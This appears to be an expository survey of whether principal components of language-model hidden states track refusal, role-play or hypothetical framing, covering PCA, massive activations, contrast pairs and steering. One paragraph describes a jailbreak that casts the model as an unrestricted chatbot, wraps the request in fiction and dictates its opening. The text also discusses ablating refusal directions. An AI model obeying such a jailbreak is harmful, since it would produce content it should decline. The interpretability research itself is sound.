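# Principal directions in language-model hidden states: do they correspond to refusal, role-play or hypothetical framing?

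## Hidden states, principal components and the three behaviours

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of measurements varies most. Karl Pearson described it in 1901 and Harold Hotelling developed it in 1933. Researchers now apply it to the hidden states of large language models, which are the long vectors of numbers that the models turn text into. Some of them have interpreted the resulting directions as behaviours: refusing a request, playing a character, or treating a request as fiction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the use of PCA on hidden states to Jeffrey Elman in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. In 1991, Elman used PCA to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network through a sentence, word by word.

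### What a hidden state is

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. An attention module brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the update at layer $\ell$ as

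$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

A token's hidden state at layer $\ell$ is the value of $h_\ell$ at that token; many papers call it an activation. GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the models in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), have hidden states of 768 and 3,584 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. If a reply is about to open with an apology and a refusal, something in that hidden state already makes those words likely. To find it, a researcher has to pick a layer and a token position, and the choice can change the result.

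### Why researchers look for directions

Single coordinates of the vector tend to respond to several unrelated things at once, so researchers look at directions, which combine many coordinates. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction. If a hidden state has a large projection onto this direction, the model is representing the input as strongly involving fur.

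The general claim behind this is the linear representation hypothesis. In Barez and colleagues' version, a direction $\phi$ represents a concept if the projection $\phi^\top h$ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and if adding or subtracting $\phi$ changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Some of the early evidence came from word vectors. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) cites the familiar example that the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". For behaviours, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) gives a testable prediction that the projection onto a single direction should rise or fall steadily with the presence of the property.

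*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they count as the same. A strong version is that every concept has its own direction and that a hidden state is approximately a weighted sum of these directions. A weak version limits this to some concepts. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. Whether the hypothesis holds matters in practice because steering methods depend on it, as the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) points out.

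Even if the strong version is true and a concept has a direction, hidden states may not vary much along that direction, and PCA measures only variance.

### Refusal, hypothetical framing and role-play

Refusal is the easiest of the three to recognise. For example, a user asks a chat model how to make a handgun, and the model replies that it cannot help, perhaps with a reason or a safer suggestion. Hypothetical framing is a way of asking in which the user says that the question is for a novel, or asks the model to imagine a world where the forbidden thing is ordinary. In role-play, the model speaks as a character, such as a pirate, a defence lawyer or an AI system without rules.

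Real prompts mix the three behaviours. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse a handcrafted jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. It tells the model that it is an experimental chatbot with no safety policy to obey, then asks it to imagine conducting a fictional study of how hypothetical online communities promote divisive ideologies. It also specifies the cheerful opening words of the answer. The prompt thus combines a role, a hypothetical frame and an attempt to prevent a refusal.

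Refusal is a property of the model's reply, hypothetical framing is a property of the prompt, and role-play can be either, since a user may assign a character that the model declines to play. A researcher can label a prompt as fictional by reading it, but has to run the model and read its reply to label a refusal properly. In a collection of jailbreaks, most fictional prompts are also harmful, so a direction that separates them from plain questions could reflect the fiction, the harm, the expected refusal or the length of the prompt.

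### How PCA works

Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, summarizes the procedure in three steps: arrange the data in a matrix, subtract the mean of each measurement, and compute the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix or, equivalently, a singular value decomposition.

Let $X$ be the matrix after centring, with one hidden state in each of its $n$ rows and one coordinate in each of its $d$ columns. The covariance matrix is

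$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}X^\top X.$$

The variance of the data along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top C v$. Maximising this over unit vectors gives $Cv = \lambda v$, so the direction of greatest variance is an eigenvector of $C$, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along it. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component has the largest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

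Singular value decomposition (SVD) reaches the same directions without forming $C$. It factorises the centred matrix as

$$X = U\Sigma V^\top,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the principal components, $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ on its diagonal, and $U\Sigma$ gives each hidden state's position along each component. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that the variance along component $k$ is $\sigma_k^2/(n-1)$. The explained variance of the component is its share of the total:

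$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j} = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

Barez and colleagues put each hidden state in a column instead of a row, so the directions are in $U$. This difference can confuse readers comparing papers.

Four points in two dimensions are enough to see all of this. Take $(2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Their mean is already zero, and

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 6 \\ 6 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

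The eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 16, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 4. The singular values are their square roots, 4 and 2. The first component explains $16/20$, or 80%, of the variance, and the second explains 20%. Dividing by $n-1$ or $n$ changes the variances but not their shares of the total.

The vector $(-1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ is an equally valid first component, because flipping the sign of an eigenvector gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Two software packages can therefore return opposite signs for the same data. Researchers have to look at which examples lie at the "positive end" of a component before they can claim that refusals lie there.

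PCA also requires its directions to be at right angles to each other, but the directions a model uses may not be. If the directions for refusal and hypothetical framing were 60 degrees apart, PCA could return at most one of them exactly. Many researchers suspect that models hold far more features than they have dimensions, in which case most of the features must overlap at least slightly.

### What labels add

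Nothing in the calculation above refers to what the four points stand for. Suppose each is the hidden state of one prompt. A researcher who knows which prompts the model refused can compute a direction in a much simpler way, by subtracting one average from another:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} h_i,$$

with the refused prompts in group $A$ and the answered ones in group $B$. This is the difference of means, and for these two groups it gives the refusal direction. To compare it with a component, researchers use cosine similarity,

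$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 for directions that agree, 0 for directions at right angles and $-1$ for opposite ones.

If the model refused only the prompt at $(2,2)$, the difference of means is $(8/3, 8/3)$. Its cosine similarity with the first component is 1, so the first component is the refusal direction. If the model refused only the prompt at $(1,-1)$, the difference is $(4/3, -4/3)$ and the cosine similarity is 0, so the first component is perpendicular to the refusal direction. PCA gives the same first component, with the same 80% of the variance, in both cases because the points are the same.

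The same thing happens with real data. Jolliffe and Cadima run PCA on nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component, with 78.8% of the variance, is overall size, and the second, with 16.7%, is an aspect of shape. A compact cluster, thought to be a separate species, stands apart from the other teeth along the second component rather than the first.

Two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3 is far above chance. Two directions with that similarity still differ substantially, because the squared cosine is only 0.09 and the other 91% of one direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other direction. Hidden states do not spread evenly over their space, so directions estimated from them can have higher cosine similarities by chance than random directions do.

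Agreement with a label is still only a correlation. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers change the hidden state and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of the direction,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and the sign. Ablation removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along the direction. For a unit vector $v$,

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v.$$

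Ablating the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ turns the point $(3,1)$ into $(1,-1)$ and leaves the point $(1,-1)$ unchanged. Steering moves both points by the same amount. Pan and colleagues write suppression as $x - \alpha v$. If $\alpha$ is fixed, this is steering with a negative sign. It becomes ablation only if $\alpha$ is set for each hidden state to that hidden state's projection onto $v$.

### Three kinds of data

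Studies that report "the first component" of a model have often decomposed different things.

Some analyses apply PCA to raw hidden states collected over many tokens or prompts. The first component is then the direction along which those states differ most, for whatever reason. PCA is sensitive to scale, so a few coordinates with very large values can dominate the result. Language models have such coordinates. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the first component in Llama-3.1-8B accounts for about 97% of the variance when the sample includes the first token of each text, and about 3% when it doesn't.

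Others decompose the change that fine-tuning makes to hidden states. Pan and colleagues fit a map $h_{\text{after}} \approx W h_{\text{before}} + b$ from a model's hidden states before safety fine-tuning to those after it. They then apply SVD to $W - I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and interpret components as refusal, hypothetical framing and role-play. If training changed nothing, $W - I$ would be zero. The first component is the unit vector $v$ that maximises $\|(W-I)v\|$, which is the direction in the old hidden state to which the fitted change responds most strongly. The singular values measure how far $W - I$ stretches each direction, regardless of how much the hidden states vary along it, so a direction can come first here and be negligible in a PCA of the raw states. Pan and colleagues note that an ability the model already had, such as recognising toxic content, may also leave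 no trace in this decomposition.

In a third group of studies, hidden states are averaged before PCA. A researcher might average them over all responses in which the model plays one character, repeat this for many characters, and run PCA on the averages. Averaging cancels much of the variation between responses, so the first component becomes the main contrast among the chosen characters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default persona of language models to a linear direction, and prompting can move models away from it. The results depend heavily on the choice of characters. In the same model, a cast of villains and helpers could easily produce a different first component from a cast of people from different centuries. There are also few data points, one per character, and $n$ averages can yield at most $n-1$ components after centring.

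Centring can remove the effect of interest when the data are differences between paired prompts. Suppose a researcher takes the same requests with and without a fictional frame, subtracts the hidden states, and gets the differences $(3, 0.1)$ and $(3, -0.1)$. The effect of the frame is the mean difference, $(3,0)$. Centring subtracts this mean and leaves $(0, 0.1)$ and $(0,-0.1)$, so the first component is $(0,1)$, which is at right angles to the effect but accounts for 100% of the variance. Without centring, the first direction is $(1,0)$, which matches the effect. Jolliffe and Cadima complain that some fields use the name SVD only for the uncentred version, so readers can't always tell from the name of the method in a paper whether the data were centred.

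### The question in precise form

A component $v$ found without labels matches a behaviour such as refusal if the projection $v^\top h$ separates refused prompts from answered ones, including prompts not used in the PCA, and if length, topic or some other difference between the two groups does not explain the separation. The model uses $v$ if steering or ablation along it changes the refusal rate by more than a similar push along an arbitrary direction would, while the model still writes sensible text.

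A direction may track refusal as a by-product, even if no later layer depends on it. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction which turns refusal on and off when steered may not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

There is reason to doubt that large components will pass either test. Shlens notes that PCA assumes large variance marks important structure, and calls this "a strong, and sometimes, incorrect assumption". In the benchmarks that Barez and colleagues cite, PCA did worse than most other methods at both detecting concepts and steering, although it beat sparse autoencoders (trained networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions) in some tests of where a model holds a piece of information. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* directly compares the variance of directions with their use in the model's computation. In the final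 layer of GPT-2 small, two principal components hold 90% of the variance. By the paper's measure, however, the computation needs between 70 and 90% of the full width in all six models examined, so most of the directions that matter to GPT-2 small's output lie among its low-variance components.

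## What the largest components of hidden states usually track

The first principal component of raw hidden states usually tracks properties such as whether a token comes first in the text or how long its vector is. It rarely corresponds to a behaviour. Researchers have tried to predict refusal from components of raw hidden states, without success.

### Massive activations

The largest components of hidden states most often come from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first token of the text. These values depend little on the text's content.

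Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan summarise how massive activations arise in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. An MLP in an early layer writes a very large value into the hidden state. Because later layers only add to the hidden state, the value persists into the middle of the network. Attention modules then direct much of their attention to the affected tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. The attention weights at each position must sum to 1, so when no earlier token is relevant, a sink token can absorb the weight with little effect on the result.

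The first component's share of the variance rises and falls with these values. In Pythia-160M, a small open model whose twelve layers are numbered from 0, the share is 5% for the vectors that enter layer 0, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. It stays above 87% through layer 8, lies between 45% and 78% over the last three layers, and drops to 6% after the model's final rescaling step. In three untrained copies of the model, the share never rises much above 5%, so the effect comes from training. At the middle layer of ten models, Delisle and Tan found that the share ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

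One outlying token per text can do this because variance depends on squared distance. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the tokens in a sample sits at a distance $D$ from all the others. The gap between the two groups contributes

$$p(1-p)D^2$$

to the variance along the line that joins them. In texts of 128 tokens, first tokens make up $p = 1/128$ of the sample. If the ordinary tokens have total variance $V$, the gap accounts for 97% of the overall variance when $p(1-p)D^2 = (97/3)V$, which gives $D \approx 65\sqrt{V}$. The first token then lies about 65 times as far from the other tokens as they typically lie from their own mean. Fewer than 1% of the tokens determine the first component.

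The effect is smaller in longer texts. With the same outlier in texts of 2,048 tokens, the gap would account for only 67% of the variance. Delisle and Tan measured a similar decline in Pythia-160M, from 88% with 128-token texts to 67% with 512 tokens and 33% with 2,049.

If the first component holds 97% of the variance, a behaviour that carries a tenth of the rest accounts for only 0.3% of the total. It would look negligible in a list of explained variances, even if it were the largest difference that the content of the prompts produced. Real models have components of about this size. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the first component holds 92.4% of the variance and the second holds 0.69%, which is about 9% of the remaining variance.

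Explained variance can mislead in the same way when researchers use it to score a method. Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduce 99.96% of the variance in the hidden states but miss 33% of the variance outside the first component.

### Which tokens go into the sample

To correct for this, Delisle and Tan recomputed the first component's share without the first token of each text, and then also without special tokens, such as the marker many tokenizers add at the start of a text.

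| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token works for GPT-2 and for Llama with its usual start marker. It fails for Llama without the marker, presumably because other tokens then take on the massive values. Two researchers who dropped the first token from the same Llama model could therefore report variance shares of 3% and 91% solely because their tokenizer settings differed.

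Dropping the first token barely changes the first component's share for Qwen-2.5-7B. For a related model, Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan dropped every token whose vector was more than five times the median length. This removed only 0.8% of the tokens but cut the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7, and from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18.

A model may still depend on a first component of this kind, even though the component has no behavioural meaning. Delisle and Tan replaced every token's projection onto the first component with the average projection and measured the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. The loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B, while the same edit along random directions had almost no effect. When they used a separate average for each token position, Llama's loss returned to 2.60,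 so Llama seems to use only the information about position in this component. Qwen's loss fell only to 4.44, so position explains just part of its dependence on the component.

Intervening earlier did more damage. Removing the direction from the output of a single early MLP raised Llama's loss to 10.91. Restoring the original projection at the middle layer barely reduced the loss, which suggests that the layers in between also depend on it. GPT-2 was an exception. Its loss hardly changed when Delisle and Tan removed the direction from either of the two MLPs that write most strongly along it.

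This complicates any causal test of a large component. If ablating the first component of Qwen reduces refusals, that may be because the ablation broke the model.

### Last tokens, differences and vector length

Many studies of refusal and role-play avoid the worst of this problem. Some use only the hidden state at the last prompt token, which leaves out the first position. Centring also removes any large value that is the same for every prompt.

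Other methods subtract the hidden states of paired prompts. In a model that reads from left to right, later tokens cannot affect the first token's hidden state, so if two prompts begin with the same token, subtraction leaves zero at that position. At later positions, subtraction cancels a massive value to the extent that both prompts share it.

Neither choice always prevents a single component from dominating the variance, though. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Gemma 3 4B 85 prompts built from contradictions, paradoxes and other philosophical puzzles, along with ordinary statements for comparison. Although Lee recorded the hidden state only at the last prompt token, the first component at layer 12 still held 92.2% of the variance.

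Its projection had a correlation of 0.99995 with the norm of the hidden state, which is the length of the vector. This happens when all the hidden states point in nearly the same direction $u$ and differ mainly in length. If $h_i \approx s_i u$, the norm of each state is about $s_i$ and so is its projection onto $u$, so the first component is a measure of length. Lee then divided each vector by its norm and ran PCA again:

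$$\hat h_i = \frac{h_i}{\|h_i\|}.$$

The first component's share fell to 26.1%. Both checks take only a few lines of code, and a study that interprets a dominant first component should report them. However, rescaling also discards any information the model encodes in the length.

Lee's plots of the first two components did not separate the four kinds of prompt, which Lee had labelled coherent, contradictory, paradoxical and underdetermined. But a linear classifier trained on the labels separated coherent prompts from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.79 at layer 18, where chance is 0.5. The hidden states therefore contained information that the PCA plots did not show. The experiment is small, and every coherent prompt was a control written to match an incoherent one, so the classifier may have learned some other difference between controls and originals. Classifiers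 that used only prompt length or wording scored 0.54 or less, so simple differences in length or wording are unlikely to explain the result.

Vector length also explains the first component in Pythia-1.4B, where Delisle and Tan found a correlation of about 0.9998 between the two across all tokens. A linear regression on the first component alone explained about 5% of the variation in how uncertain the model was about the next token. A regression on the whole hidden state explained 74%, with or without the first component. For the frequency of the current token in the training sample, the figures were 0.2% for the component and 93% for the hidden state, again with or without the component.

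In Llama-3.1-8B, the component explains 32% of the variation in how unlikely the next token is under the model, but random directions explain just as much. Random directions at right angles to the component explain less than 1%. The result probably comes from predictions at the outlying tokens, which are so far from the rest that they show up along almost any direction.

### Word length

A component can track a surface feature of the text even when the data are differences. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that represent relations between words, such as that between a country and its capital. If a model has such a direction, the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" should be roughly parallel to the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern".

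In an early layer of Gemma-2-2b, the steps were usually far from parallel. The first component mainly tracked word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. Subtraction did not remove length because the words in a pair differ in length as well as in meaning. Li and colleagues also found distractor directions they could not match to any clear property of the words.

They removed these directions with linear discriminant analysis. For groups of differences that share a relation, this method looks for directions $w$ that maximise

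$$\frac{w^\top S_{\text{between}}\, w}{w^\top S_{\text{within}}\, w},$$

where $S_{\text{between}}$ measures how far apart the groups are and $S_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the members of each group differ. Word length varies a lot within the country-capital group, so it gets a low score. After this step the parallelograms became much clearer. The method needs to know which pairs belong together, however, so it gives up the main attraction of PCA, which is that it works without labels.

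Jailbreaks have the same problem on a larger scale, since a request wrapped in a story is usually much longer than the plain request.

### How the choice of prompts decides the component

Even after a researcher deals with outliers and surface features, the first component depends on which prompts are in the sample. The formula $p(1-p)D^2$ applies here too, with $p$ as the fraction of prompts that the model refuses and $D$ as the distance between the average refused prompt and the average answered one. If the model refuses half of the prompts, the gap contributes $0.25D^2$ to the variance. If it refuses 2%, the gap contributes $0.0196D^2$, about 13 times less, even though the model is the same.

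If half of the prompts in the second sample had a fictional frame, fiction would produce a larger component than refusal, even if the refusal gap were three times as wide. Adding more refused prompts could reverse the order, so the ranking of components depends partly on the mix of prompts in the sample.

Some researchers have tried to use this dependence by designing prompts that vary mainly in the property they want to find. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out, without using true-or-false labels, whether a model represents a statement as true. They turned each question into a contrast pair with one true and one false answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

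Let $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ be the hidden states for the "Yes" and "No" versions of question $i$. In a simple model of what happens, their difference is

$$h_i^+ - h_i^- = c + t_i\tau + \text{noise},$$

where $c$ is the constant effect of ending in "Yes" instead of "No", $\tau$ is the direction that separates true from false, and $t_i$ is $+1$ if "Yes" is correct and $-1$ if "No" is correct. Burns and colleagues subtracted the mean of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state and did the same for the "No" states. This removes $c$. When the right answers are evenly split, it leaves $t_i\tau$ intact, because $t_i$ averages to zero. They then took the differences, ran PCA, and sorted the questions by whether their projection onto the first component was above or below zero.

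Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and commonsense questions. Averaged over five models, it classified 70.1% of the examples correctly. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. The main method they proposed, contrast-consistent search (CCS), reached 71.2%. CCS trains a linear classifier to give "Yes" and "No" probabilities that are close to 0 or 1 and add up to 1.

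These are fairly good results for a component found without labels. But the sign of a component is arbitrary, so Burns and colleagues scored both ways of naming the two groups and kept the better one. This step uses the labels and prevents any score from falling below 50%. They also left a sixth model, T0, out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. In T0, the first component reached only 65.3%, while direct questions reached 90.5%.

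### Random words and Alice's opinion

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested whether these methods find truth or just whatever varies most. In their simplest experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the end of the rest. The contrast pairs were otherwise unchanged, with "positive" in one member and "negative" in the other.

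Before the random words were added, the first component in Chinchilla-70B classified the reviews well. Afterwards, its accuracy fell to chance (50%), and it separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts with high accuracy. CCS had a similar problem. Many of its training runs, which differed only in their random starting points, separated the two words perfectly. Logistic regression on labelled examples still classified the reviews well, so the hidden states had not lost the information about them.

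This result is puzzling at first, because both members of a pair end in the same word and subtraction ought to remove it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. Suppose the model represents the combination of the answer and the random word as well as each of them separately. Let $b_i$ be $+1$ for "Banana" and $-1$ for "Shed". The combination then adds $b_i\xi$ to the "positive" state and $-b_i\xi$ to the "negative" one, for some direction $\xi$. After centring, the difference is

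$$t_i\tau + 2b_i\xi + \text{noise}.$$

The differences still contain the random word after the subtraction, and centring can't remove it because $b_i$ averages to zero, just as $t_i$ does. The larger of the two terms determines the first component. If $2\xi = (2,0)$ and $\tau = (0,1)$, the differences are the four points $(\pm 2, \pm 1)$. The first component is then $(1,0)$, with 80% of the variance. It separates the two words perfectly but classifies the reviews with exactly 50% accuracy.

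Farquhar and colleagues next used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced a character named Alice as an expert on film reviews, gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, and then asked for the model's own view. The first component now predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment of the review. This pattern mostly held across three models and three datasets, although T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed it clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

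Farquhar and colleagues point out that this component may only detect whether two words match. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and once in the answer, so a direction for "same word twice" would produce the same results. Such a direction would again combine the answer with something else in the prompt, as in Laurito and colleagues' explanation. The results therefore don't show that the component represents a character's beliefs. If it did, it would be relevant to role-play.

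A subtler version gave weaker results for PCA. The prompt showed Alice answering questions about the topic of a text. It explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided the answer "company", so she answered correctly except when the topic was a company. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answer. The first principal component still mostly predicted the correct topic, although company texts formed separate clusters in a plot of the top three components.

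The first component did not always track a distractor in the random-word experiment either. On a dataset of encyclopedia topics, the first component in Chinchilla-70B tracked the correct answer, while the second tracked "Banana" and "Shed". T5-FLAN-XXL was also less affected by the random words. On the same encyclopedia dataset, T5-11B's first component was no better than chance, even though logistic regression could solve the task. These results show that a researcher cannot tell from the method alone what it has found.

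Farquhar and colleagues also found that changing the instructions, without inserting any distractor, was enough to alter the first principal component. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this component separated true answers from false ones poorly with a plain prompt. It did better when the prompt said to interpret each question literally, whether or not the prompt also presented "Professor Smith" as the person answering.

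### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues used their explanation to design a correction. They average the two hidden states in each contrast pair, which cancels whatever has opposite signs in the two members, and then group similar averages with a clustering algorithm. Ideally, the "Banana" pairs end up in one cluster and the "Shed" pairs in another. Next, they normalise the two sides of the pairs separately within each cluster $c$, by subtracting that side's average $\mu_c$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_c$:

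$$\tilde h_i^+ = \frac{h_i^+ - \mu_c^+}{\sigma_c^+}, \qquad \tilde h_i^- = \frac{h_i^- - \mu_c^-}{\sigma_c^-}.$$

Every pair in a cluster has the same random word, so $b_i\xi$ is constant and subtracting the mean removes it. The truth term remains because its sign varies between questions.

Laurito and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B. The table gives the accuracy on the intended question, before and after the correction.

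| Experiment | First component | CCS | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.51 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Plain prompt | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.66 → 0.65 | 0.81 |
| "Literal" prompt | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.81 |
| "Professor" prompt | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.81 |

The correction works well for random words. With Alice's opinion, it helps CCS but barely changes the first component. It has no effect on the difference between prompt wordings. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge this last limit and say their method does not separate what a model knows from what it would attribute to a character.

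Laurito and colleagues' results also weaken some of Farquhar and colleagues' conclusions. Without any correction, the first component in Mistral-7B still classified 68% of the reviews correctly when Alice gave her opinion, so it did not track only her opinion. Alice's opinion often affected the other models they tested, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. They also tried the anti-capitalist experiment on three models and could not reproduce the effect.

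The method suits truth because the true answer is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". But if a researcher pairs each plain request with a fictional version, the hypothetical frame is always on the same side of the pair, so its effect is part of the constant $c$. Normalising the two sides separately would remove that constant, as does centring the differences, with or without clustering first. The first component would then show only how the frame's effect varies between requests.

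### Variance depends on scale

Burns and colleagues raise a more basic objection to ranking directions by variance. They note that variance "is not an intrinsic quantity to a network's behavior". A network could stretch its hidden states along some direction and shrink the weights that read that direction by the same factor. If the stretch is a matrix $A$ and the next layer multiplies the hidden state by $W$, then

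$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh,$$

so the output stays the same while the principal components may change.

The four points used earlier to illustrate PCA, $(2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, had $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ as their first component. If the network stretches them threefold along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, the sum of squares in that direction grows from 4 to 36, while the sum along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ stays at 16. The first component is then $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with 69% of the variance, and the next layer can undo the stretch exactly.

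Most transformers limit this freedom by rescaling the hidden state by its overall size before each attention module and MLP, so stretching one direction also changes the scale of the others. A direction's size may therefore partly indicate how much it matters. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because a layer can apply large weights to a small direction or near-zero weights to a large one.

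Burns and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't depend on scale. They searched for a direction $\theta$ along which the centred differences $c_i$ form two tight, well-separated groups, by minimising

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{var}\{\theta^\top c_i : \theta^\top c_i < 0\} + \mathrm{var}\{\theta^\top c_i : \theta^\top c_i \ge 0\}}{\mathrm{var}\{\theta^\top c_i\}}.$$

Stretching the data along $\theta$ multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same amount, so its value does not change. The method averaged 70.2% accuracy, almost the same as the first component's 70.1%. It probably offers little protection against distractors, since prompts that end in "Banana" and "Shed" also form two tight groups. Farquhar and colleagues found that k-means, another method that looks for groups, separated prompts by the random words, as PCA did.

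## How a component is given a label and how the label is tested

PCA returns a vector of numbers for each component, and a researcher has to supply the label. Researchers commonly do this by reading the examples with the most extreme projections, listing the output words that the direction makes more likely, comparing the direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder, or asking another language model to describe it. Pan and colleagues also use relevance propagation, which traces a component's value back to the tokens of the prompt. Any of these methods can give a plausible label to a direction that has little to do with the behaviour, so researchers test labels by intervening on the hidden states.

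### Examples at the two ends

The simplest way to label a component is to compute the projection $v^\top h$ for every prompt, sort the prompts by it, and read the ones at the top and bottom. If the model refused the prompts at one end and answered those at the other, the researcher calls the component "refusal". Researchers usually label persona components from similar lists of characters.

Components are hard to label because prompts at opposite ends usually differ in several ways at once. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, for example, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The refusals in this study are admissions of ignorance, which typically begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", rather than the safety refusals discussed so far. At layer 18, a classifier that used only the first two principal components distinguished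 the 147 refusals from the 402 wrong answers with 86.9% accuracy. Always guessing "wrong answer" would score 73.2%. This result is an exception, since the largest components of raw hidden states generally fail to predict refusal.

But all 147 refusals were to questions about events after the model's training cutoff, and nearly every such question names a year. A classifier given only the wording of the questions reached 82.0%. Someone reading the two ends of these components could reasonably label them "refusal" or "recent events", and could not tell from the lists alone which label is right. The hidden states do contain some information about refusal beyond the wording. On questions from after the cutoff, Kazei reached 87.0% using 16 components at the last layer, against 77.4% using the wording.

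Extreme examples can also be unrepresentative. If a researcher reads ten prompts at each end of a sample of 1,000, the label is based on 2% of the data. A better test is to write the label first, then use it to predict where new prompts will fall along the component, including those in the middle.

### The logit lens

The last step of a language model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a direction:

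$$s = W_U v.$$

Adding $v$ would raise the highest-scoring tokens most, and the lowest-scoring tokens correspond to the opposite direction, $-v$. The method uses only the direction and the model's output matrix, so it needs no prompts.

The lens is most accurate at the last layer, where only a rescaling step remains before the output. At earlier layers it shows only the direction's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later attention modules and MLPs. The lens also returns a list of words for any direction, even a random one, and people easily find themes in such lists.

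Kazei applied the lens to a direction from a classifier trained to separate refusals from wrong answers at the last layer. The ten highest tokens were all versions of "as", and "there" was eleventh. The model's refusals most often begin with these two words. The tokens at the other end were rare and had no common theme, which makes sense because a wrong answer can begin with almost any name.

For the same data, the difference of means gave a direction whose word list mixed "as" with words such as "current", "currently" and "present". Its cosine similarity with the classifier's direction was only 0.46. This direction reflected the topic of the questions as well as the refusal. Both directions are reasonable estimates of a "refusal direction", but their word lists would lead to different labels.

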